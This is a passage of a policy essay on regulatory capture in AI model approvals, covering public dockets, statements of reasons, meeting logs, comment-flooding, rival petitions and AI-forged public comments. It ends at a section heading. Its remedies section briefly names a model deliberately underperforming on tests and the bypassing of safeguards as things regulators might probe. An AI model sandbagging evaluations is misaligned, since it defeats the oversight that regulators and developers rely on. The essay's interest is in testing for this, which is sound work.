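# Public dockets, published reasons and contact logs as safeguards against capture in AI approval decisions

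## Why might publishing the record of an approval restrain a captured regulator?

Some products, such as medicines and nuclear reactors, cannot go on sale until a public official agrees. Governments have also begun to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before developers release them. An approval decision is an official decision on whether a company may release or change a specific product. The officials who make these decisions deal with a few companies for years and rely on them for much of what they know. Their decisions can come to serve the industry rather than the public, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture.

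One proposed safeguard is to make the regulator publish the file it relied on, its reasons, and its contacts with industry. Publication may deter an official who would otherwise do a company a favour, and it may let outsiders correct an honest official who has heard only the company's side. The argument for deterrence is fairly easy to state and even to quantify, while the argument for correction depends on who the outsiders are and what they can do.

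### Favours and one-sided evidence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics often infer capture merely because an industry did well out of a decision or had a motive to seek one. Their stricter definition requires that industry repeatedly steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through intent and action. To prove this, an investigator needs an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and evidence that industry worked for the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Claims of capture usually fail for lack of evidence of industry's work, because influence leaves few traces. Publishing the record therefore helps modestly, even before it deters anyone, by supplying some of the evidence needed to tell a captured decision from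 an honest mistake.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Under weak capture, the regulator still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If they are right, a safeguard is worth having even if it only reduces industry's influence on the agency.

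A captured regulator may approve an established company's product too easily, or it may set demands that keep that company's rivals out. Most of the policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared weak regulation or none, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts also thought that US policy was not captured at the time, though there was little regulation to capture.

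One way a regulator can come to serve a company is through an exchange of favours. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, list what the regulator might get in return. Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. The hope of a later job with the company or its law firm is more pervasive, and so are personal friendships. An industry can also refrain from criticising an agency in public, or give campaign money to politicians who have power over the agency.

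In information capture, nearly all the evidence a regulator sees comes from industry, so an honest official who follows the evidence reaches the conclusion industry wanted, without any bribe or favour. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a closely related case, in which a regulator short of money accepts a company's study instead of producing its own. Both sides benefit, and neither owes the other anything. Definitions of information capture vary. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) reserves the term for control gained by swamping an agency with material, while Wei and colleagues also count agenda-setting and the selective sharing of facts.

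Scholars disagree about whether capture requires intent. Wagner holds that information capture can occur even when officials are determined to resist it and the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, such an unintended imbalance would not count as capture. The label hardly matters to the people who live with the decision, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy, because deterring officials from making bargains with companies won't fix an imbalance that arose without one.

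### The three tools

A public docket is a file, open to anyone, of the applications, evidence, comments and official documents behind a decision. It helps most against information capture, because readers can see how many of the studies came from the applicant, how the applicant ran them, and which questions nobody studied. It is much less useful against traded favours, because the parties have no reason to record them there.

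A statement of reasons is the regulator's written account of the evidence and standards that led to its decision. It puts some pressure on an official who is returning a favour, because the official must use the evidence on file to justify a decision made on other grounds. A court, legislator or journalist can use any gap in that argument to start questioning the decision. The statement is less effective against information capture, because an honest official can reason correctly from one-sided evidence and still reach the wrong answer.

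Contacts are mainly recorded in meeting logs and lobbying registers. A meeting log is the regulator's own published list of its meetings with outsiders, with the date, the people present, the subject and any papers exchanged. A lobbying register is a public list in which lobbyists or their clients report whom they contacted, on what subject and how much was spent. Both are meant to expose private communication with officials, especially ex parte contacts, in which an official and one interested party discuss a pending decision outside the record and without the other parties. A log is the natural safeguard against favours, but an imperfect one, because someone can hint at a future job for an official in a meeting logged as a technical briefing. A log can also reveal signs of information capture. If an agency held forty meetings with applicants and one with an independent laboratory, the log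 would show the imbalance even if every conversation was proper.

### Rules for everyone, approvals for one

Most of the US evidence on public participation concerns general rules, such as a pollutant limit that binds every factory in an industry. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making such a rule must ordinarily publish a proposal, take written comments from anyone, and answer the important ones in the final rule. This process is called notice-and-comment. The Act treats licensing a particular company or product as a separate kind of decision and does not require notice-and-comment for it. Other laws provide for public participation in some licensing decisions but not all. People who would be affected by a proposed US reactor can ask for a hearing, while an ordinary application to sell a new drug usually has no public comment period. Reviews of AI models before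 release, including the US pre-release review, also cover one product at a time.

The heavy presence of industry among commenters on rules is a warning for approvals too, because reading a technical file takes money and expertise in either case. Wagner, starting from the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances, argues that public-interest groups find it hardest to keep up when the issues are detailed, technical and difficult to turn into risks that donors and the press can understand. A dispute over an AI model's test results would fit that description at least as well.

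Estimates of how often public comments change proposed rules do not carry over to approvals. Researchers can compare a rule's draft with its final text, but an approval often has no public draft. A rule also affects many companies, some of which have reasons to challenge each other's figures, whereas an approval has a single applicant, which ran most of the tests and whose whole stake depends on one decision. And if the docket opens only after approval, outsiders can use it to seek a withdrawal or prepare for the next application, but not to influence the original decision.

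### Making a favour more expensive

Laffont and Tirole's model, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991, gives the clearest account of why exposure might deter an official. In the model, a monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not, so Congress overpays the company when its costs are low. Economists call this overpayment a rent. An agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It can give the proof to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

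Silence therefore has a price. If the agency reports the truth, the company loses its rent, which we can call R, and so the company will pay up to R to keep the agency quiet. But favours are a leaky way of moving value. To give the official something worth one dollar, the company must spend 1 + λ dollars, where λ (lambda) stands for everything that makes the transfer costly, including the risk of legal sanctions. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a reward r for reporting, provided that the company cannot afford to match the reward:

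(1 + λ) × r ≥ R

Suppose R is 100. The minimum reward is then 80 if λ is 0.25, and 50 if λ is 1. Anything that raises λ lowers the reward needed to secure honesty and, in the model, makes society as a whole better off.

Laffont and Tirole give ethics laws as an example of what sets λ. They were not writing about dockets or meeting logs, so applying their model to publication is an extension rather than one of its results, though a small one. If publication makes a favour more likely to be discovered, it raises the favour's expected cost. A docket might also reduce the agency's power, which in the model comes entirely from being able to say that it found nothing. An agency that must publish every test report it receives has less room to make that claim.

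In the model, the company never bribes the agency when Congress designs its payments well. The threat of collusion still does damage, because Congress has to pay the agency to report honestly and give the company weaker incentives to cut its costs, so that there is less rent to protect. A regulator can therefore have a clean contact log and still face a serious temptation to collude.

Congress in this model also reads everything the agency reports and always acts on it. Real readers are less reliable, and an example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. An official gains 20 by favouring a company but loses 100 if the favour is discovered and someone acts on it. For that to happen, a record must exist, someone able to understand it must read it, and someone must have the power to act on it. The chance of a penalty is the product of these three chances, each conditional on the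 earlier steps having happened.

| Illustrative case | A record exists | Someone able reads it | Someone can act on it | Chance of a penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Perfect records, nothing else | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Better readers only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 14.4 |
| More power to act only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 22.5 |
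| Better readers and more power to act | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 36 |

At the starting point, the official expects to lose 9 and gain 20, so the favour is worthwhile. With better readers and more power to act, the expected loss rises to 36, and the favour is no longer worthwhile. Perfect record-keeping alone raises the expected loss only from 9 to 10, which deters nobody. Because the chances multiply, the weakest one, here the power to act, limits how much improving the others can help. A law that requires a regulator to publish everything but gives nobody standing to challenge what they find improves the factor that was already strongest.

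Two things could upset this arithmetic. First, the gain of 20 could rise. Publication means a company must offer more for a favour, but a company with enough at stake can do so, and the right to release a frontier model may be worth far more to a developer than avoiding any penalty is to a civil servant, although large favours are harder to hide. Second, some favours work better in the open. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a company that deals with regulators over time and finds that it may prefer to reward them with lucrative jobs rather than hidden payments, because everyone can see the jobs and today's officials learn that the company rewards leniency. A published list of where former officials went to work could even advertise these rewards, unless a rule on later employment comes with it.

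### When there is no deal to find

The calculation assumes an official who knows they are doing something wrong, but information capture involves no such official. Agrell and Gautier keep the three players of the earlier model and change what passes between them. The regulator can pay for its own measurement of the company's costs or take one that the company offers free. The company's measurement is less accurate, and the company gladly supplies it because the inaccuracy leaves it with more rent. The political authority above them can tell that a report has arrived, but not who produced it or how good it is. So the regulator passes on the company's figures and keeps the money it would have spent on its own, without committing any offence, and nobody can be punished if the figures turn out to be wrong. In terms of the table, the penalty falls from 100 to zero, so the expected penalty is zero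 whatever the chance of detection.

A public docket would change one assumption in that story. If every study names who produced and paid for it, the authority and everyone else can see that the regulator did no measuring of its own. They would still need a better study to find out how accurate the original is.

Agrell and Gautier describe cases in which regulators relied on industry's work. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration set its vinyl chloride standard in 1974, it used an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million, roughly a quarter of the estimate. The agency adopted a standard anyway, so the case is better evidence of dependence on industry's numbers than of a distorted decision. In Sweden, the energy regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme for compensating customers after power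 cuts, written by the electricity companies' own association. When parliament pressed again for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and amounts in that scheme. Both regulators lacked a rival estimate or draft from someone with the means to produce one, and neither case involved a secret that a meeting log would have uncovered.

More publication can make matters worse. Wagner traces how US reformers of the early 1970s won open records and wider access to agencies' decisions, and argues that excessive technical detail then obscured the system they had opened. Agencies must by law consider everything they receive, but almost nothing requires participants to be brief. Well-funded participants can keep sending letters, memoranda and petitions, while groups with less money stop reading. She blames the lack of any filter on submissions, not openness itself. A bloated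 docket can weaken deterrence as well as correction. In the illustrative table, if excess submissions cut the chance of an able reader from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected loss in the last row would fall from 36 back to 9.

Wei and colleagues suggest different remedies for different mechanisms of capture. They suggest stronger transparency requirements to counter lobbying, gifts and donations. To counter information capture, they suggest bringing people from outside industry into the process early, and reporting and monitoring duties that would let officials verify what companies tell them. These remedies are untested, but it makes sense to separate them. Disclosure restrains a corrupt official by making discovery more likely. It helps an honest but badly informed official only if outsiders can contest the evidence, so they need to see it in time, be able to repeat or challenge the tests, and have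 a right to an answer.

That kind of contest is difficult with AI models. An outsider who wants to dispute an approval may need access to the model and to hazardous capability findings, which are test results showing that a model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. But publishing a finding in full could show an attacker what to try, and publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever copies them run it, would give the model to everyone.

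## Who fills the public docket, and does it change the decision?

Outsiders can contest a company's evidence only if they take part, and the dockets of US agencies hold decades of records of who does. Almost all of these records concern general rules, not approvals. Researchers have used them to measure how many comments each side files, how much technical detail the comments contain, and whether the final text moves towards what a side wanted. Members of the public send most of the comments on a few famous rules, while businesses and large advocacy groups write most of the technical comments. It is much harder to establish whether comments change decisions, and the studies disagree.

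### Who comments, and in how much detail

Marissa Martino Golden (1998) studied eleven rules at three agencies and found that businesses and their associations filed most of the comments at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road-safety regulator, but not at the housing department. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) found a much wider gap in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, for which law students coded the docket indexes of 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limits toxic air pollution from one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Industry filed 81% of the formal comments, an average of 35 per rule, and public interest groups filed 4%, an average of 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

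State governments outnumbered the public interest groups by almost two to one. In a subsample of 35 rules, the states that took a clear position mostly asked for more protection, although states often disagreed with each other about the same rule. Counting only companies and public interest groups therefore underestimates the support for stricter limits.

Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air-toxics rules. Public interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments on those 12 rules and 1.35 on the rest. Most of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups may have drawn the press to these rules rather than the reverse. Industry commented more on rules that cost more, but cost made no difference to how much public interest groups commented.

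On famous rules, by contrast, a docket with a million comments may be the work of a few advocacy organisations. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord assembled 58 million comments from 44,774 federal rulemaking dockets, covering 2005 to 2020, and traced form letters to the organisations that had written them. According to *Public Pressure*, 100 organisations mobilised over 80% of all public comments, and most of them lobby in the same public interest coalitions. Companies rarely run campaigns that imitate a grassroots movement (astroturfing), and when they do, they are nearly always responding to a large campaign by a public interest group. Each signature on a form letter can still come from a real person who agrees with it.

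In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) used lists of technical terms to search all 88,925 comments on five federal climate and energy rules. They had found in earlier work on the same rules that individuals sent 98% of the comments. Organisations used the technical terms heavily, either across many issues or in depth on one, and a single comment from two natural gas associations ran to 43 pages. Individuals mostly wrote about climate change in general terms, and the great majority of them copied one of fewer than ten templates.

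Counting keywords is a crude test of detail, because a comment can use the right vocabulary and still contain poor evidence. But it does separate detail from volume, which other writers have sometimes confused. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, describes the 81% from the air-toxics study as industry's share of the detailed comments. Wagner and colleagues based that figure on the docket index, which gave each comment's type, sender and date but did not rate its content. Industry's share of the detailed comments may have been higher than 81%, but they did not measure it.

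### What happened to the final text

Researchers usually measure the effect of comments by comparing the proposed rule with the final one. EPA publishes a discussion of the significant comments with each final rule, and Wagner and colleagues coded those discussions. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Most of these changes (83%) weakened the rule in some way. Rules with more industry comments also tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

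EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one. This suggests that EPA didn't treat all comments the same. Without that result, industry could simply have gotten more changes because it asked for more, since it submitted 81% of the comments and 83% of the changes weakened a rule. Wagner and colleagues raise a possible, fairly innocent explanation for the difference in rejection rates. A court may strike down a final rule that goes beyond what the proposal led people to expect, and removing a requirement is less likely to surprise people than adding one.

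The measurements are rough in other ways. EPA generally did not name the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. Their coders often disagreed. Agreement on the changes that public interest groups won scored only 0.36, far below the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. The method also could not distinguish large concessions from small ones, although fewer than a fifth of the changes dealt only with deadlines or paperwork.

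Golden found no undue business influence in the eleven rules she studied. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business's influence also grew with its share of the comments. Daniel Carpenter and several co-authors later found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment on US financial rules and more likely to get changes they wanted. But wealthier organisations can pay for analysts as well as access, so this association does not show what persuaded the regulators.

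Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* tests whether public pressure helps comments change rules, using a sample of rules, some with mass campaigns and some without. Coders compared what 256 coalitions and lone organisations had asked for with what the agency did, on a scale from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (they got most of what they wanted). The study found little evidence that a campaign directly improved a coalition's chances. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress joined them, but the legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

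Two environmental rules from *Policy Influence* illustrate the result. Fifteen environmental organisations gathered almost 944,000 comments in support of a rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, and they obtained some of the changes they sought, a score of 1. On an earlier rule about measuring fine particles in the air, three environmental groups ran no campaign and also scored 1. The comments may still have had an effect, because groups may choose when to campaign according to their chances of winning, and an agency that expects a campaign may adjust its draft beforehand, leaving less to change later. The sample also leans towards contentious rules, because very few ordinary ones attract a campaign.

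Outsiders seem to influence rules at different stages in different agencies. Wagner, West and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberative Rulemaking*, followed 125 rules at EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from the early 1980s to 2009. Outsiders did influence the rules, but much of the influence came before or after the formal comment period. The three agencies dealt with outsiders so differently that the researchers warn against generalising from any one of them. That is a good reason not to treat the air-toxics figures as typical of US regulation.

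Some of the better evidence against full capture comes from petitions, in which an outsider asks an agency to write, change or repeal a rule. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, tracked every such petition to three agencies outside the environmental field from 2000 to early 2016. Businesses petitioned more than others by some measures, but they did not control what the agencies took up. The agencies mainly used petitions to make small technical adjustments and largely ignored ambitious requests, especially those that might hurt a petitioner's competitors. Walters accepts that the adjustments probably benefit regulated companies on the whole, since many relax existing rules. Many small relaxations together could matter a good deal, even if no single one looks like capture.

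### Does filing most mean winning?

Pierce's short 2012 essay in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, links participation directly to outcome. Regulated companies filed most of the detailed comments on the air-toxics rules, and so, "not surprisingly", most of the changes favoured them. But the same pattern could arise without bias.

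Industry might win because it is sometimes right. A manufacturer knows things about its own plant that officials don't, and if it shows that nobody can meet a proposed requirement, weakening the rule also improves it. None of the coding schemes records whether a change was justified, which a researcher would have to judge against an outside standard such as the statute. Wagner and colleagues offer a little evidence of this kind. Courts decided cases on six of the air-toxics rules, and environmental groups successfully challenged five, with judges sometimes rebuking EPA for failing to protect public health as the law required. These cases are better evidence of a tilt towards industry than any count of comments, but the groups presumably sued over the rules they thought worst, so the five can't be treated as representative of all 90.

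An agency may also anticipate objections, and this can distort the measurements in either direction. Suppose an agency wants to limit a pollutant to 50 units. If it expects complaints, it might propose 30 and then retreat to 50. A researcher comparing the proposal with the final rule would record a victory for industry, although industry had gained nothing. If companies instead persuaded the agency to accept 70 before it published a proposal, and both the proposal and the final rule set the limit at 70, the researcher would record no change, although industry had gained 20 units.

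Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA pads its proposals much with requirements it is willing to drop, because courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising on others. The agency also cannot know in advance how many objections will arrive. Pierce expects agencies to do the opposite and put industry's preferred terms into the proposal so that they will not have to defend leaving them out. This is plausible because industry and EPA have heavy private contact before proposals are published. If it is common, comparing proposals with final rules understates industry's influence.

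Findings about who comments also depend on which rules are studied. Industry submits almost all the comments on technical limits for factory emissions, while prominent climate rules attract tens of thousands of form letters. AI approvals could resemble either. The release of a famous frontier model might attract many short letters, while an important change to an existing model's safeguards might attract comments only from the developer.

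Industry almost certainly supplies a very large share of the technical evidence on many rules, and its comments probably move final texts somewhat in its direction. To call that capture under the test Carpenter and Moss propose, someone would also have to show that the public interest suffered. Apart from the lawsuits, these studies rarely try to show this.

### Filter failure, step by step

Wagner uses the term "filter failure" for the way excess material defeats an open docket, and her account starts with a legal safeguard. US courts require an agency to respond adequately to every well-supported criticism of a proposed rule, and may strike down the rule if it doesn't. As Pierce explains, this gives companies a strong reason to file detailed, data-heavy objections. For each one, the agency must either change the rule or spend staff time explaining why it won't, and a poor response may give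 the company grounds to sue. A company therefore has reason to keep adding objections after it has raised the important ones.

Pierce gives an example of why the public's side struggles to read everything in a docket. A rule would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten companies $1 billion. Each person has $10 at stake, so nobody would sensibly spend more than that on studying the rule. Each company has $100 million at stake and can easily justify spending $10 million on lawyers and consultants. The rule is worth making, but an official who learns about it from comments and meetings will mostly hear from the ten companies. Advocacy groups exist partly to solve this problem by pooling small contributions from many people. But they have few technical staff, and each additional report in the docket takes time they could have used for another rule.

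Groups that drop out also lose much of their legal power, because someone who didn't raise an objection during the comment period generally cannot raise it in court afterwards. In 2004, a federal appeals court held that public interest groups had forfeited several challenges to an air-toxics rule because they had not filed written comments. An agency that knows this has less reason to worry about the absent groups and can reduce its legal risk most by satisfying the companies that remain. Some of the bargaining takes place after the rule is final. Wagner and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, which found that 44% of the significant EPA rules it examined drew at least one petition for reconsideration or lawsuit. About half of these disputes ended in settlements, most of which involved only industry.

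Two parts of this chain, the duty to respond and the penalty for failing to comment, are well established in law, but it is much less certain that the volume of material drives groups away. EPA issued 73% of the 90 air-toxics rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of those lawsuits, which are cheap and nearly always succeed. Groups might have ignored the details of the rules because the dockets overwhelmed them, or because they achieved more by forcing EPA to issue any rule at all. The deadlines may even have increased EPA's dependence on industry, since an agency in a hurry needs data that industry already has.

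Public interest groups returned after the rules became final. Industry alone filed nine of the recorded petitions and lawsuits, public interest groups alone filed four, and both sides took part in the other seven. The gap between them was much smaller than in the comments.

An approval process with no comment period and no duty to respond would not have this problem. But a legislature that tried to open up AI approvals by copying notice-and-comment would create it. The developer could file thousands of pages of test results, and a university laboratory with three people able to read them would have a few weeks to respond.

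### Rivals who file to delay

A company may also flood the docket of a competitor's product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts citizen petitions, in which anyone can ask it to take or refrain from an action. Makers of brand-name drugs have used them to ask the FDA not to approve a cheaper generic version until it meets further conditions, such as additional tests. Each month of delay can be worth a great deal to the brand-name company, so a petition can pay for itself even if the FDA rejects it.

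Congress tried to limit the practice in 2007. The law now forbids the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of a petition unless public health requires it, and sets a deadline for the agency's answer, currently 150 days. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016) found in *Citizen Petitions* that from 2011 to 2015 the FDA denied 92% of the petitions covered by this law. The high denial rate suggests that many petitions had little merit, but it doesn't show how long they delayed any drug. The FDA has told Congress that petitions delay very few approvals, but the agency's scientists and lawyers still have to spend time answering them.

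In the most extreme known case, the drug company ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits, by the Federal Trade Commission's count, while trying to keep generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin off the market. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments and approved generic versions in 2012. The Commission sued the company in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier. They did not decide whether the petitions were a sham.

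This bears more directly on AI than most of the research on rules, because it concerns the approval of individual products. Rival developers would be among the few outsiders able to evaluate a frontier model's safety evidence, and some of their criticisms would probably be right. But they would also profit from each week a competitor's model stayed off the market. Excluding them would remove some of the best-informed critics of the model. The regulator could instead set a firm deadline for objections, require new evidence for later ones, and allow the approval to proceed unless an objection identifies a serious risk. These limits would have to leave room for real dangers discovered late.

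### Forged and AI-written comments

The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign's marketing companies had fabricated people's consent. The broadband companies had ignored signs of the fraud, but investigators did not find that the companies knew of it. One college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

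The FCC had proposed repealing the rules before any of these comments arrived, and it went on to repeal them, so the case is weak evidence on whether forgery changes decisions. If agencies give form letters as little weight as the research suggests, forged ones may not change the final text much either. But forged comments still attach people's names to opinions they never held, and politicians can cite the meaningless totals. An agency may also respond by distrusting all comments from individuals, including those from people with something important to report.

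Fake comments no longer need to be copies of one another. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal docket, where they made up more than half of the total, then told the agency and withdrew them. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Language models have improved enormously since then, so readers are unlikely to do better now.

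By 2026 the technique was in commercial use. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that opponents of proposed limits on gas appliances in southern California had used an AI-powered advocacy platform to send the regional air regulator more than 20,000 comments before it rejected the limits in 2025. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written the comments. It is unclear how many comments used someone's name without permission and how many came from willing people who had help writing them, and the board members might have rejected the limits anyway. There seems to be no reliable count of AI-written comments across federal dockets, and AI-detection software makes too many mistakes to establish whether a particular comment was written by AI.

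AI will probably matter more for technical objections than for mass letters, because agencies already know how to group similar letters and set them aside, but they have to answer technical objections one by one. A company that can generate a plausible 60-page critique in an afternoon can file many more objections at almost no extra cost, which would make filter failure considerably worse. The same tools could help a small group read a docket it would otherwise have to ignore. Which effect is larger may depend on whether the agency has to respond to every argument or only to those that someone has verified.

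### Who answered on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy on AI. It received more than 10,000 responses and published them in April. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers sent detailed proposals, as did trade associations, universities and advocacy groups. A large number of individuals wrote too, many of them artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work without permission.

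Anyone can therefore look up what the main AI companies asked for, but the responses are much less useful for judging the companies' influence. OpenAI, for example, wanted federal policy to override state AI laws and to protect the use of copyrighted material in training. The plan published in July directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, and it left copyright out. The administration was already hostile to state regulation, so it may have agreed with OpenAI before reading its response. Officials published no draft to compare with the final plan and had no duty to explain why they accepted some suggestions and ignored others. A future AI regulator could likewise publish every comment on an approval without outsiders being able to tell whether anyone had read them.

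### Remedies for an unequal docket

Paying someone to argue for the public addresses the imbalance most directly. Many US states employ an advocate who represents consumers in cases about electricity and gas prices. California also requires utilities to reimburse outside groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision of its utilities commission. A funded advocate for AI approvals would need engineers, computing power and access to the model, because a lawyer alone could not challenge a developer's test results. The advocate's office could also be captured, or have its funding cut when it became inconvenient. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission the power to fund public participants in 1975 and later took it away. Reimbursing several independent groups would make it harder for one appointment or budget cut to leave the public unrepresented, though groups paid only after a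 decision would need enough money to participate until then.

Holm and Goodwin recommend technical assistance for the public, more weight for evidence from personal experience, and forms of participation beyond notice-and-comment. In *New Analysis Finds “Participation Gap” in Shaping Public Protections, Calls for Reforms*, their employer, the Center for Progressive Reform, also recommends new institutions to support participation. These ideas suit a rule about traffic or pollution, where residents know things that officials don't. They would help less with testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack, though users may well be the first to notice other kinds of model failure.

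Length limits are a very easy way to control volume, and courts already impose them on legal briefs. For an approval, the limit should apply to arguments and not to data, since a cap on test results would give an applicant an excuse to omit the unfavourable ones. A developer could submit its complete results with a summary of, say, 30 pages, and objectors could have the same allowance. Companies might evade a limit by dividing their case among several friendly organisations, though something like the reverse already happens. Most of the 129 businesses, associations and state regulators that opposed the fine-particle rule sent short letters endorsing one 63-page comment by an industry group. An agency could encourage this by asking participants with the same position to file jointly.

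A regulator would get more out of limited expertise by asking targeted questions. An open invitation to comment on a model's safety mostly favors people with the resources to read everything. A regulator could instead ask whether a particular test would detect a model that was deliberately underperforming, or whether anyone had managed to bypass a specified safeguard. A small laboratory could answer one such question well. But a regulator that has heard mainly from the developer may ask only the questions the developer expects, so commenters should always be able to raise issues that the questions leave out.

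A rule requiring commenters to disclose who paid for a filing would be easy to add. The US Supreme Court already demands something similar of outsiders who submit briefs in its cases. Disclosure would help readers identify an academic study funded by the applicant, or a consumer group funded by a rival. It would not stop someone willing to forge names. Preventing forgery requires checking identities, and a rule on identity has to protect employees who want to report a problem without losing their jobs.

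A more drastic answer is to relax the courts' control. In The Regulatory Review, Pierce urged supporters of effective regulation to reconsider their attachment to comment procedures enforced by courts. He pointed to the steamboat safety rules of the 1850s, which officials issued in under three years without such procedures or judicial review, and which reduced explosions by over 80%. Freeing a regulator from the duty to answer every objection would weaken the incentive to file so many. It would also remove the legal threat that enabled environmental groups to get five air-toxics rules overturned. Requiring the regulator to answer only objections that could change the outcome, with repeated points grouped together, might keep most of that benefit. But someone would have to decide which objections qualify, and a captured regulator would have a strong incentive to choose the ones that are easy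 to answer.

Of these remedies, funding probably matters most for AI, because the others organise the debate without providing anyone to argue against the applicant. No one has convincingly tested any of them in AI regulation. Length limits and targeted questions cost little and are easy to reverse, so a new regulator could try them on some approvals and compare the results, provided it recorded which objections changed its decisions.

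## Do meeting logs and lobbying registers curb private access?

A docket holds what people file, but companies also make their case in meetings, phone calls and messages, often before an agency has opened a file. Governments have banned these contacts, logged them, or made lobbyists report them. The resulting records show a good deal about who gets to talk to officials, but there is much less evidence that keeping records has changed who gets access.

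### The law on private contacts

The strictest US rule applies to formal hearings, which resemble trials. Under *5 U.S.C. § 557*, outsiders with an interest in a case may not privately discuss its merits with officials likely to take part in the decision, nor may those officials start such a discussion. If a private discussion takes place, the official must put any written messages, and a memo on the substance of anything said aloud, on the public record. A party that knowingly broke the rule may have to show why it should not lose its case for doing so. The ban begins at the latest when the agency announces the hearing, or earlier for anyone who already knows that one is coming.

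The ban would therefore usually not cover advice that a developer received a year before applying. It would also not cover any approval for which the law requires no formal hearing, which includes most ordinary product approvals.

Where the ban does apply, it can cover people who are neither the applicant nor an opponent. The US energy regulator once tried to exempt "market monitors", private bodies that watch electricity markets for abuses, so that they could talk freely to its decision-makers. A trade association of power companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the exemption in 2004 (the opinion is on FindLaw). Independent laboratories that test AI models might be in a similar position, because they may have both information the regulator needs and commercial interests of their own.

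The law is looser for general rules. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court reviewed the FCC's limits on the films and sports that pay television could show. The FCC's own account of its private contacts ran to more than 60 pages. The court objected that there might be one record for the public and another for insiders. It told officials to refuse private discussions once they had published a proposal, and to file a summary of any that took place.

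In *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (1977), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined the decision and a 1959 case that looks more like an approval. In the 1959 case, the FCC was deciding whether to move a television channel from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis, and the court found private contacts improper although no law required a formal hearing. A few identifiable companies stood to win or lose something valuable, as they would when a regulator decides whether to approve a frontier model. For ordinary rules, though, the Conference opposed a general ban on private contacts, which it thought would make the process slow and expensive and might keep out relevant information.

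The courts soon retreated as well. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which concerned pollution limits for coal-fired power stations, the same appeals court let EPA keep meeting outsiders after the comment period, as long as it put anything of central relevance in the docket. EPA did not have to summarise a meeting with the president. The court accepted that such a meeting could change the outcome, as long as the public record supported the final rule. If an AI developer persuaded the White House to press a regulator, the regulator's docket might therefore not show it.

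### Recording contacts instead of banning them

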